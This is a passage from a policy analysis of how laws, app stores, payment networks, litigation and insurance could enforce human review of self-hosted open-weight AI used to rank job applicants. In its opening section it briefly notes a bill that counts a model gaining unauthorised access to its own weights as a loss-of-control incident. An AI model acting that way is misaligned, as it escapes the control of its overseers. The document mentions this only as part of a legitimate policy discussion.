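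The bill mentions model weights in three places. When the department updates its definitions each year, it must consider how companies make their weights available. A company that receives an order must preserve its weights. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario, one of the incidents that can trigger an order, includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill doesn't require anyone to recall or disable copies. If a large company both hosted a model and published its weights, an order would stop the hosted version, but downloaded copies would keep running. A later rule could extend the definitions to publishers, but publishers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

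The requirement that the company notify each operator or user of the order "to the extent practicable" could still be useful. For a gated model, the list of accounts that accepted the terms would make notification practicable, at least for people who downloaded from the original page.

The bill's sponsors were worried about other dangers. Rep. Ted Lieu called for its passage because, he said, advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it remains unclear what kill switches would shut off. Under this bill, they would not shut off models running on downloaded weights.

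### Whether a store could check human review

The agency's employee installs Ollama or a similar program from the developer's website, downloads the weights from a repository and writes a script, all without using an app store. Even if the program came through a store, reviewers would find little to object to, because they would be reviewing a general tool for running models.

If a vendor sells a CV-ranking app through a store, the store could check the app's design. It could refuse an app that sends rejection letters without showing a person the CV, much as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be built so that people can oversee them. A reviewer can test for this in minutes with a few invented CVs.

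An app store or model repository can identify a nudify app with one test photo, but it can't use a test like that to check whether a recruiter reads the CVs that a ranking tool sorts. The reading happens in an office months after the review, and the tool produces the same list of 50 names whether or not anyone looks at the other 1,950 CVs.

The app could record how long each CV stayed open. If a recruiter confirmed 1,950 rejections in ten minutes, the record would show about 0.3 seconds for each, too little time to read a CV. But the app would have to send this record to the store, along with information about how a firm treats named applicants, and the agency would lose the privacy that was a main reason for hosting its own model. A recruiter could also leave a CV open without reading it. And the agency can delete the recording function from its own script, or never write one.

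An app store can enforce rules about what features software must offer, while a model repository can at most refuse to host a file. If the law requires an agency to keep records, an inspector can read them on the agency's workstation without involving an app store.

### Instructions and defaults

Repositories can still help firms that want to comply or don't know that they have to. An agency that builds its own tool has no vendor to write its instructions, and a repository is the one place it is certain to visit. Model cards could carry those instructions, and 498 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had one. But only 183 of the models had documents containing any keyword on harmful bias or uniformity, and warnings are often as general as "may generate harmful content". The paper proposes a standard safety card that states where a model came from, what shaped its behaviour and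 how it performed in safety tests.

For hiring, a model card could warn that ranking applicants makes the user a provider under EU law, and could include test CVs for measuring bias and draft instructions for the recruiter. The programs that run models could offer a template that saves every score and shows it next to the CV. The agency could switch all of this off, but most people keep default settings, and an employee who has never heard of Article 25 has no reason to delete the logs.

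Copies are also a problem here, because a volunteer who quantises a model may publish it with a shorter model card. A repository could fix this fairly easily by displaying the original card on every page marked as a copy.

A gate could also ask whether the user intends to make decisions about people, and show the relevant duties to anyone who answers yes. Some users would answer no and rank applicants anyway. The repository would not know, but it would have a dated record that the account holder had seen the question. In Colorado, where a firm can lose its 60-day cure period for a knowing breach, an agency whose employee had clicked past that page would find it harder to claim ignorance.

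## Card networks and payment processors

A firm can download an open-weight model for free, but it still needs customers to pay for its own work, which gives card networks such as Visa and Mastercard influence over businesses of every size. The networks have banks cut off sellers of banned products, and they require every business that takes cards to follow a security standard. Human oversight rules are more like the security standard because they govern how an otherwise lawful business works, whereas cutting off payments suits products that should not be sold at all.

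### How a network's rules reach a small shop

A card payment involves at least five parties. The customer gets the card from an issuing bank, and the shop has an account with an acquiring bank. When the customer pays, the shop sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which uses the card network to ask the issuing bank for approval. The issuing bank reserves the money and transfers it later, often within a day.

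Visa contracts with banks, and the acquiring bank passes Visa's rules on to the shop through its contract with the shop. If the shop breaks a rule, Visa can fine the bank, which recovers the money from the shop or closes the shop's account. A bank that keeps ignoring the rules can lose the right to open merchant accounts.

Acquiring banks also have their own money at risk. As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*, a bank has to refund customers who dispute their payments if the shop has disappeared. Banks therefore refuse some kinds of business and charge others much more. They commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's takings for 90 to 180 days.

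Many small sellers connect to the bank through a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which has its own list of banned businesses. The processor, the bank or the card network can each cut off a seller's payments, and the seller may never find out which one did.

### Following the money behind spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the weakest point in the business behind spam email. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and tried to buy from them. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 revealed the seller's bank. These sellers used only 13 banks, and the researchers estimated that three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

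The sellers could cheaply replace almost everything except their merchant accounts. A new domain name cost under a dollar, and servers were available on demand. A new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who could supply one in less than five days. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank. They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks involved, but they had not yet seen what would happen if somebody closed the accounts.

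When brand owners began complaining to the card networks about individual merchant accounts, McCoy and colleagues studied the effect. They followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit-software programmes for two years. Each programme took payments centrally for many websites. The researchers attempted 676 orders and completed 429, through 30 banks. They also knew which accounts had drawn complaints, and when. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

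The table shows what happened to the next order after an account went out of use.

| Next order | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

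Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, and a seller that moved could lose more than $1 million in withheld takings. But the complaints did not make pharmacies more likely to stop selling. Software sellers did stop more often, although 16 accounts are too few to rely on. Messages on Russian-language forums are better evidence that they stopped. One participant wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", referring to the counterfeit-software trade.

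McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened, so no bank had a reason to take these sellers on. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough.

The surviving sellers adapted. Two programmes that sold software kept their accounts by replacing the complaining company's products with other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Pharmacies began to disguise what they sold. When the study started, close to 90% of their payments carried the correct category code for medicines, but in the last two months nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through a car rental firm in Spain.

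Sellers also learned to spot investigators, who had to buy something to discover which bank a site used. Some pharmacies demanded a photo ID or a prescription from new customers and lost sales as a result. According to McCoy (2016), rogue processors were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

The recruitment agency would not need any of these tricks. An investigator can't make a test purchase from it, because applicants pay nothing and clients buy a shortlist that looks the same however the agency made it.

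### Civitai, Steam and Itch.io

In 2025 payment companies pressured sites that host both lawful and harmful material. The case closest to open-weight AI is Civitai, a site for sharing image models. According to Civitai (2025), processors told it in January to remove all "not safe for work" content, mostly pornography, or lose payment processing.

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped creators earning money from images of real people, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, Civitai told users that its card processor was leaving anyway. The processor left a day early.

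The number of people buying Buzz, Civitai's own currency, fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some buyers may have left because of the content bans, so the loss of card payments may not explain the whole drop. Civitai tried gift cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency, and in October it launched a separate safe-for-work site that took cards through Stripe. By November 2026 the main site was also checking model listings for mature content, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). A model could have a different description on a sister site, civitai.red, but the downloadable files were the same on both.

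404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 banned models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face. Payment processors could pressure Civitai because it sold things to its users. Anyone can share a free model through a site that doesn't depend on such sales, so the files remained available elsewhere.

Collective Shout, which campaigns against pornography, put pressure on the game stores Steam and Itch.io. On 11 July 2025 it published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child abuse, according to 404 Media. Four days later Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content", citing payment companies' rules. It removed hundreds of games.

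Itch.io went much further, hiding every game marked as adult from its search and browse pages on 23 July. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the company explained that Steam approves each game before sale and could pick out individual titles, whereas Itch.io had over two million pages that anyone could publish and label. It also said it was too small to "push back". *No Mercy*, a game that had provoked the campaign, had been off Itch.io since April.

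The search ban hid games that the campaign had not targeted, including some about abusive relationships or coming out. Reports also named the prize-winning *Consume Me*, about a teenager's eating disorder, but Itch.io's founder said in a correction to PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* that the game had never appeared in search because it did not meet other requirements.

By 1 August Itch.io had begun listing free adult games again, but paid ones would return more slowly, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). Itch.io stopped accepting Stripe payments for adult material and looked for other processors. Customers kept the games they had bought. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers lost their income or moved elsewhere.

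### Who answers for a cut-off

Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center, objected that nobody outside the payment companies knew exactly what those companies had banned. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Clark described a system with "no accountability or transparency" that campaigners could turn against gay and transgender creators next.

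Mastercard replied in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said it allows all lawful purchases and only requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Valve, which runs Steam, said Mastercard had not spoken to it directly despite Valve's request, and that processors had cited a Mastercard rule on transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Stripe told Itch.io that the restrictions came from its banking partners.

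All of these statements could be true if a network writes a broad rule, a bank that fears a fine interprets it cautiously, a processor interprets the bank's wishes even more cautiously, and a small platform hides everything that might be a problem. The developer whose game disappears then has nobody to appeal to, because each company can refer the complaint to another.

Critics made similar objections long before 2025. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of campaigns against counterfeit goods, warns that payment companies can harm lawful sites because those sites have so few alternatives. The EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that card processors refuse even licensed online pharmacies that require a prescription, while rogue pharmacies lie about their business and keep taking cards. The false category codes that McCoy and colleagues found support the claim that rogue pharmacies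 lie. In *Stripe shut down my indie word game and won't clarify why*, a developer says Stripe refused them as a "restricted" business after they made test purchases with their own card. Stripe reversed the decision after several exchanges.

The networks' defence is strongest for counterfeit goods, where the law is clear and the brand owner can say whether a seller has permission, and weaker where the rule is vague. A bank that had to police "meaningful human review" would have the same trouble as an app store, and would probably either ignore the rule or drop customers who had done nothing wrong.

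### A security standard for the shop's own computers

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the closest precedent for private rules for computers that small firms run themselves. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on the first version in 2004 and later set up a council to maintain it. Its 12 requirements, which apply to small cafés as well as airlines, include encrypting card numbers, limiting which employees can see them, keeping access logs and testing for weaknesses.

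The proof a merchant has to provide depends on its size. Visa requires a yearly on-site assessment for merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year (level 1). Merchants in level 2 (one to six million) and level 3 (20,000 to one million online transactions) normally fill in a questionnaire about their own systems. For all other merchants (level 4), the acquiring bank largely decides what proof it wants. Few banks could inspect all their level 4 merchants. A bank that spent two hours a year on each of 100,000 small merchants would need about 110 full-time employees.

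The questionnaire is shortest for shops that send customers to a payment company's page and never handle card numbers. A shop that stores card numbers on its own server gets the longest version, with hundreds of questions. The standard therefore encourages small merchants to let a payment company handle card numbers, which probably improves security more than answering the questionnaire does.

Merchants with internet-facing systems may also need a scan by an approved company every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested six scanning services on an online shop they had built with known flaws. None fully followed the scanning rules, and some certified the shop while serious flaws remained. They then checked 1,203 real online shops with their own tool and found at least one disqualifying flaw in 86% of them.

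Enforcement often begins after a theft of card data. Issuing banks notice that many of the cards used for fraud had been used at the same shop, and the network traces the shop through its acquiring bank. The network can charge that bank for the fraud and fine it, and the bank's contract lets it pass the cost on to the shop. Visa collected about $13.3 million from the banks of the American shoe retailer Genesco after a breach, and Genesco sued to get the money back.

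Cisero's, an Italian restaurant in Utah and a much smaller business, had a similar dispute. After card networks suspected it of leaking card numbers, its bank took about $10,000 from its account and sued it for roughly $80,000 more, *Wired* reported in 2012. Two forensic firms had found no conclusive evidence of a theft, though the restaurant's till software had been storing card numbers it should not have kept. The owners argued that they had never agreed to the rules the networks used to set the charges. A small firm in this position has to fight its bank in court over a penalty set by the card networks.

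### How many merchants comply

Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard, has published the best-known figures on compliance between yearly validations. The share of companies that still met every requirement when Verizon checked rose from about one in nine in the early 2010s to 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and recovered to 43.4% in 2020. Most of these companies were large enough to pay for an assessment, and even they often let their controls lapse after the assessor left.

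Less is known about small merchants. Around 2011 Visa reported that 97% of its largest American merchants had validated their compliance, but it gave no percentage for the roughly five million small merchants in level 4 and described their compliance only as "moderate". Validation figures can also overstate compliance, since the 97% includes merchants that passed their yearly check even if they later stopped complying.

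Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds. If fewer than half of companies comply at any moment, most victims will be non-compliant even if the standard protects nobody. Investigators who look hard enough for a fault at a breached company will also usually find one.

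Still, PCI DSS binds millions of small firms by contract to a fairly detailed technical standard without a public inspector, which no AI oversight rule has yet done. Nevada law also requires businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS.

### What the agency's bank could check

The agency got its model for free and sells a recruitment service rather than AI, so card networks and payment processors have no AI payment to block. Its payment for a graphics card looks the same as a gamer's.

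A card network could in theory add an oversight standard to its merchant rules, but these might not reach the recruitment agency at all. Its clients are local employers, which can pay its invoices by bank transfer, so the agency could stop taking cards to avoid the standard and lose little. To bind the agency, the standard would have to be in the contract for its ordinary business account, and most banks would have to adopt it, or the agency could move to one that hadn't. The spam sellers struggled to find a new bank because most banks refuse that kind of customer, whereas most banks want recruitment agencies.

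The table compares the checks behind PCI DSS with what they would reveal about the agency if every bank adopted such a standard.

| Check | With card security | With the agency's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | The network counts each shop's transactions. | The bank cannot see that software ranks applicants, or how many. |
| Questionnaire | The shop describes its own systems. | The agency describes its own review, and the bank has to believe it. |
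| Outside scan | It finds flaws in systems open to the internet. | It finds nothing, because the workstation accepts no outside connections. |
| Signs of a breach | Stolen cards lead back to the shop. | Rejected applicants leave no trace in any bank's data. |
| Charge after a breach | Banks can add up the fraud. | No bank loses money when the agency rejects a suitable driver. |

The last two rows matter most. Card security rules have some force because the companies that write them can detect the losses and also bear them. Unless a law gives it one, a bank has no comparable interest in how its customer treats job applicants.

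The bank could ask to see the model's logs, the rejected CVs and the recruiters' notes. It would need staff who can judge a hiring decision, and the agency would have to give it the personal data of people who never dealt with the bank. In the EU, the agency would need a legal basis to share this data. A bank could more easily check whether documents exist, but as with New York City's audits, it would see only what firms chose to show it.

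A questionnaire would therefore be the main tool, and the penalty for ignoring it would have to be much heavier than a typical fee. If the bank charged €30 a month for a missing form, the agency would pay €360 a year, against the €24,000 it saves when nobody reads the CVs. It could also avoid the fee by falsely ticking "yes". Closing the account would hurt far more, but a bank would be reluctant to drop a profitable customer over an answer it couldn't verify. A cautious bank might instead refuse any recruiter that mentioned AI, which would penalise those that answered honestly.

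Like a question on a licence renewal form, the questionnaire would at least tell agencies that the rules exist, and a false answer could be used against them later. Like the card standard, it might also push agencies towards vendors. If agencies that bought a ranking tool had to answer ten questions and those that built their own had to answer 200, some would replace their own model with a vendor's, though their recruiters might still approve every ranking without reading it.

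## Civil liability and insurance

Unlike a bank, a suitable driver suffers a loss when the recruitment agency rejects them, and can sue. A lawsuit needs an injured person and a defendant, regardless of what software the defendant used or where it ran. The driver knows whom to sue because the agency's name is on the rejection letter. Once a case is under way, a court can order the agency to hand over its logs, CVs and emails, including those on a back-office workstation.

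### What a claimant needs

The claimant must first suspect that software was involved in the decision, and few rejected applicants do. A vendor's tool can leave a pattern, since someone rejected by 100 employers through the same website may start to wonder about the website. The agency's model rejects only people who apply to the agency, so it leaves no such pattern across employers.

The claimant then needs evidence. A vendor keeps its own records and has little reason to destroy them for a customer's sake, but with a self-hosted model the agency holds the only copy. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence, and a US judge who finds that a party deliberately destroyed electronic records can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party. It is much harder to punish an agency that routinely deleted its logs before anyone complained.

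Finally, the defendant must be able to pay damages. Self-hosting doesn't change how much the agency can pay, but when a firm builds its own tool, there is no vendor to sue, and the vendor is often the richest possible defendant.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, an American company whose software employers use to manage applications. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes, according to his complaint. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

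American law prohibits job discrimination by employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that employers hand part of their hiring to Workday's software, which makes Workday their agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but found the agent theory plausible. She let him pursue claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally.

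An agent normally works under someone else's control, but Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the law requires only a right of control. Employers can't inspect how Workday's software ranks people, but in Chang's view they keep that right because they can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. Chang adds that private suits matter more than they did because in 2025 the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools, and the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. These steps didn't change the statute that Mobley relies on.

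The agent theory does not cover every software maker. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin compared software that merely applies an employer's own criteria to an Excel spreadsheet that the employer operates. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. The publisher of a general open-weight model that others self-host has an even stronger defence, because it has no contract to screen anyone and doesn't know that the agency exists.

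The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join the age claim. It covers people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020, if the AI did not recommend them and either reported this to the employer or rejected them automatically. The weight each employer gave to the result did not affect who was covered, whereas under New York City's hiring law it determines whether the employer needs an audit.

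Finding these people depended on Workday's records. The company acknowledged that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and could look up an applicant's score with the customer's consent. Its customer contracts restrict access to applicants' data except under a court order. No outside company has such records for the agency's model.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. It argues that most of those who joined have no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it. It adds that 112 employers had enabled a disputed feature and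 nearly 500 had not, but applicants described the same rejections and silence from both groups. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday has had mixed results so far. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she later let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. After nearly four years, the case has established that a vendor can be a defendant, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and nobody has won any money.

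### The SafeRent settlement

Tenants had more success with a similar argument. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the management company replied: "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening."

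The score came from SafeRent Solutions, which screens tenants for landlords. Louis and others sued SafeRent and the management company in 2022. They said the score did not account for the voucher, although public housing authorities pay on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent, and was based on credit histories that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 the judge let the federal discrimination claims against both companies proceed, partly because the tenants had adequately alleged that owners relied solely on the score, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the tenants' lawyers, Cohen Milstein.

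SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault. For five years, it may not give landlords a score or an accept/decline recommendation for voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024) says that an independent organisation the plaintiffs accept must validate any new score before SafeRent uses it. The court can enforce the terms for five years.

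The settlement pushes landlords back towards looking at an applicant's full record, as an oversight rule would have required. Louis sued over discrimination rather than the missing human review, but the manager's inability to overrule the score helped show that the score had decided the outcome. She also knew whom to sue. US credit-reporting law generally requires a landlord or employer that rejects someone because of an outside company's report to name that company. A firm that ranks people with its own tool and data normally has no such report to disclose.

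### The agency in place of the vendor

If the recruitment agency is in the United States and its own model ranks women lower than men, the agency is easier to sue than Workday, because plaintiffs do not have to prove that it is an employer's agent. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, expressly covers employment agencies of any size, as long as they supply employers that the law covers, generally those with at least 15 employees. Clients that let the agency choose candidates for them could also be liable.

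| | Ranking tool from a vendor | General chatbot on a company's servers | The agency's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the software company a plausible defendant? | Yes, if courts accept the theory against Workday | Rarely, because it did not offer a hiring tool | Hardly ever |
| Is the agency? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are its clients? | Yes, if they left the selection to the agency | The same | The same |
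| Who has the scores? | The vendor and the agency | The hosting company, for as long as it keeps them, and the agency | The agency |
| Who might reimburse the agency? | The vendor, if the contract says so | Usually nobody, for discrimination | Nobody |

In disparate-impact cases under Title VII, claimants can recover lost pay but not compensation for distress or punitive damages, which limits the sum at stake. In the New York example, the batch's shortlist included 30 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women. An even ranking would have shortlisted 25 of each, so women lost five places. If clients hire one in five of the people on the shortlist, women lost one job. If that job pays $40,000 a year and the woman who missed it needed six months to find a similar one, the lost pay is $20,000 for that batch, or $240,000 over 12 monthly batches.

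Nobody can tell which women lost those 12 jobs. Courts sometimes divide the money among everyone affected, which here would be $20 for each of 12,000 applications. No one would sue for that alone, so the applicants would need a class action and lawyers who expect the agency to pay their fees if the case succeeds.

The claimants would also need records of more than one batch. American courts usually look for a gap of about two standard deviations or more before they rule out chance. For a single batch the gap is:

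(0.03 − 0.02) / √(2 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) = 1.4

Two such batches together give 2.0, and a full year gives 5.0. The proof therefore requires that the agency kept its rankings for months and that somebody knows the applicants' sex. Such demographic information can easily be missing, as the age data was in Workday's case. Federal rules generally require employers to keep applications for a year, but none requires the agency to keep the scores of a tool it built itself.

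Human review would help the agency only if it changed the outcome. A recruiter who reads every CV and still follows the ranking leaves the same gap between men and women, and the agency would have to show that its method is job-related and necessary for the business.

### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not negligent. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not say whether software is a product.

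The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's own device or is provided as an online service, so self-hosting makes no difference. It treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. Source code alone is not a product, because the directive regards it as information. The directive doesn't mention model weights, which a developer can publish without any program to run them, so a court may have to decide whether they are a product or information.

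Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a quantised model is probably exempt. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption. Some "open" licences also restrict use too much to count as open-source. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can be commercial too. A firm that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

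The directive covers a tool that a firm makes only for itself. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and putting a product into service includes its first use in the course of business. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. An agency that fine-tunes a general model to rank job applicants changes the model's purpose and creates a new risk, which would probably be a substantial modification. The agency is the manufacturer whether or not this counts as one, and the publisher of the original model is not liable for defects that the agency introduced.

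Yet the directive does not help a rejected applicant. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Its preamble states that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists product liability for deployers of modified models among the legal tools for governing open weights. That is right for software that injures people, but product liability does not reach most of the decisions about jobs, loans and housing that oversight rules cover.

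If two doctors in private practice adapt a downloaded model to suggest drug doses and a wrong dose injures a patient, the patient could bring a product liability claim against them as manufacturers. The injury is a kind of harm that product liability covers, and the patient would not have to prove that either doctor was careless.

The rules on evidence would also help the patient. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. A doctor who kept no logs would have trouble rebutting these presumptions. An applicant with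 a claim about a ranking model needs similar help but can't get it from this directive.

### What the withdrawn directive leaves to national law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a breach of duty had caused a system's harmful output. One of the breaches it listed was designing a high-risk system that people could not effectively oversee. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

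Fault-based claims remain under national law, where the injured person normally has to prove carelessness, harm, and that one caused the other. Causation is the hardest of the three to prove for an applicant who has never seen the model.

Discrimination law is more helpful. Under EU rules, a claimant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this to a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. Once an employee showed that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove the system was fair. The same reasoning would suit an opaque ranking model, but the applicant needs the averages first. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected engineer wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else and on what criteria. The court held that she had no right to the information, but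 that a complete refusal to give any could count against the company.

National rules can also point the claimant to a different defendant. Germany's Federal Labour Court decided in 2014 that a rejected applicant must claim statutory compensation for discrimination from the employer with the vacancy, not from the recruitment firm it used. Compensation is limited to three months' pay for someone who would not have been hired even without the discrimination, so ten such claimants for a job paying €3,000 a month could cost the employer up to €90,000. The employer would then have good reason to demand reimbursement from the recruitment firm and, before the next contract, to ask how it makes its shortlists.

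The GDPR comes closest to compensating people for a missing human review. A person who suffers damage, financial or not, because a firm broke the regulation can sue, and the firm escapes liability only by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. Claimants must show some actual damage, and awards are small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for losing control of one's data in a Facebook leak. If a court awarded €100 to each of the 1,500 people whom the agency rejected without reading their CVs, that batch would cost the agency €150,000, more than the €90,000 that the AI Act allows as a fine on an agency with a €3 million turnover. However, all 1,500 people would have to claim, which would take unusual organisation.

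### When the firm cannot pay

A small firm may not have enough money to pay a large damages award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that this also changes how firms behave before anyone is hurt, because they cannot lose more than they own.

Suppose that unreviewed rankings give the agency a 5% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm. Reading every CV costs €24,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The reading prevents more harm than it costs:

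(5% − 1%) × €1,000,000 = €40,000 a year

A firm that expected to pay for all of the harm would therefore read the CVs. But if the agency owns only €200,000, the reading saves it much less:

(5% − 1%) × €200,000 = €8,000 a year

The agency is financially better off skipping the reading and risking bankruptcy, because the reading pays for itself only if the agency has at least €600,000 to lose (€24,000 / 4%).

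Shavell also found that such firms have too little reason to buy insurance. Full cover without review would cost the agency at least €50,000 a year (5% of €1 million), but the agency expects to lose only €10,000 of its own money (5% of €200,000). Because the agency bears only part of the harm, it will also take on risky activities that a richer firm would avoid.

The standard solution is to make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. An insurer that can check for human review would charge at least €50,000 without it and €10,000 with it. The agency would then spend €24,000 on reading the CVs to save €40,000 in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell whether anyone reads the CVs, it charges everyone the same and the agency has no reason to read them. In that case, as Shavell explained in a 2005 paper, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful than they would be without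 insurance, because they no longer risk their own assets.

The example also assumes that every harm leads to a claim. If only one in ten does, the difference in premiums shrinks to €4,000, which is too little to make the agency read the CVs, even if the insurer is perfectly informed. The real share is probably lower, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software ranked them. Compulsory insurance would cover claims that an agency can't pay, but applicants will rarely make claims unless agencies fulfil their duty to tell them about the software.

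### What insurers exclude and what they cover

No general rule makes recruitment agencies insure against claims over AI, and some insurers have been trying to avoid covering such claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for professional and directors' liability policies. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

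The effect on the agency depends on which policy it has. General liability policies usually exclude hiring disputes anyway, so a rejected applicant's claim would more likely come under employment practices insurance, which covers discrimination claims against employers, or the agency's professional liability policy. A Berkley-style exclusion in the professional policy would leave the agency with little or no cover for its ranking tool.

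Neither exclusion depends on where the model runs. Verisk's definition covers systems that learn from data and can create content such as text, so it includes a language model that writes a score and a reason. An older statistical program that only outputs a number would probably fall outside it.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla, with Lloyd's insurers, began offering a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Both depend on testing a particular model, which suits vendors better than the agency. A vendor can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, but the agency is the only user of its fine-tuned model, which changes whenever the agency retrains it.

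Human review plays a small part in these insurance products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and an audit. One of the standard's controls is to flag high-risk outputs for human review. No widely used policy seems to make cover depend on a person reviewing each decision.

A firm that uses a hosted model may expect its supplier to fill these gaps. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that self-hosted models may come without a supplier's promise to cover the customer's losses, including those from discriminatory output. In hiring, the agency gives up less protection than this suggests, because large AI companies' standard promises mainly cover copyright claims, and their terms commonly limit other liability to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. At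 $10 a batch, that would be $120. A vendor of hiring software may offer more, particularly to a large customer that can negotiate.

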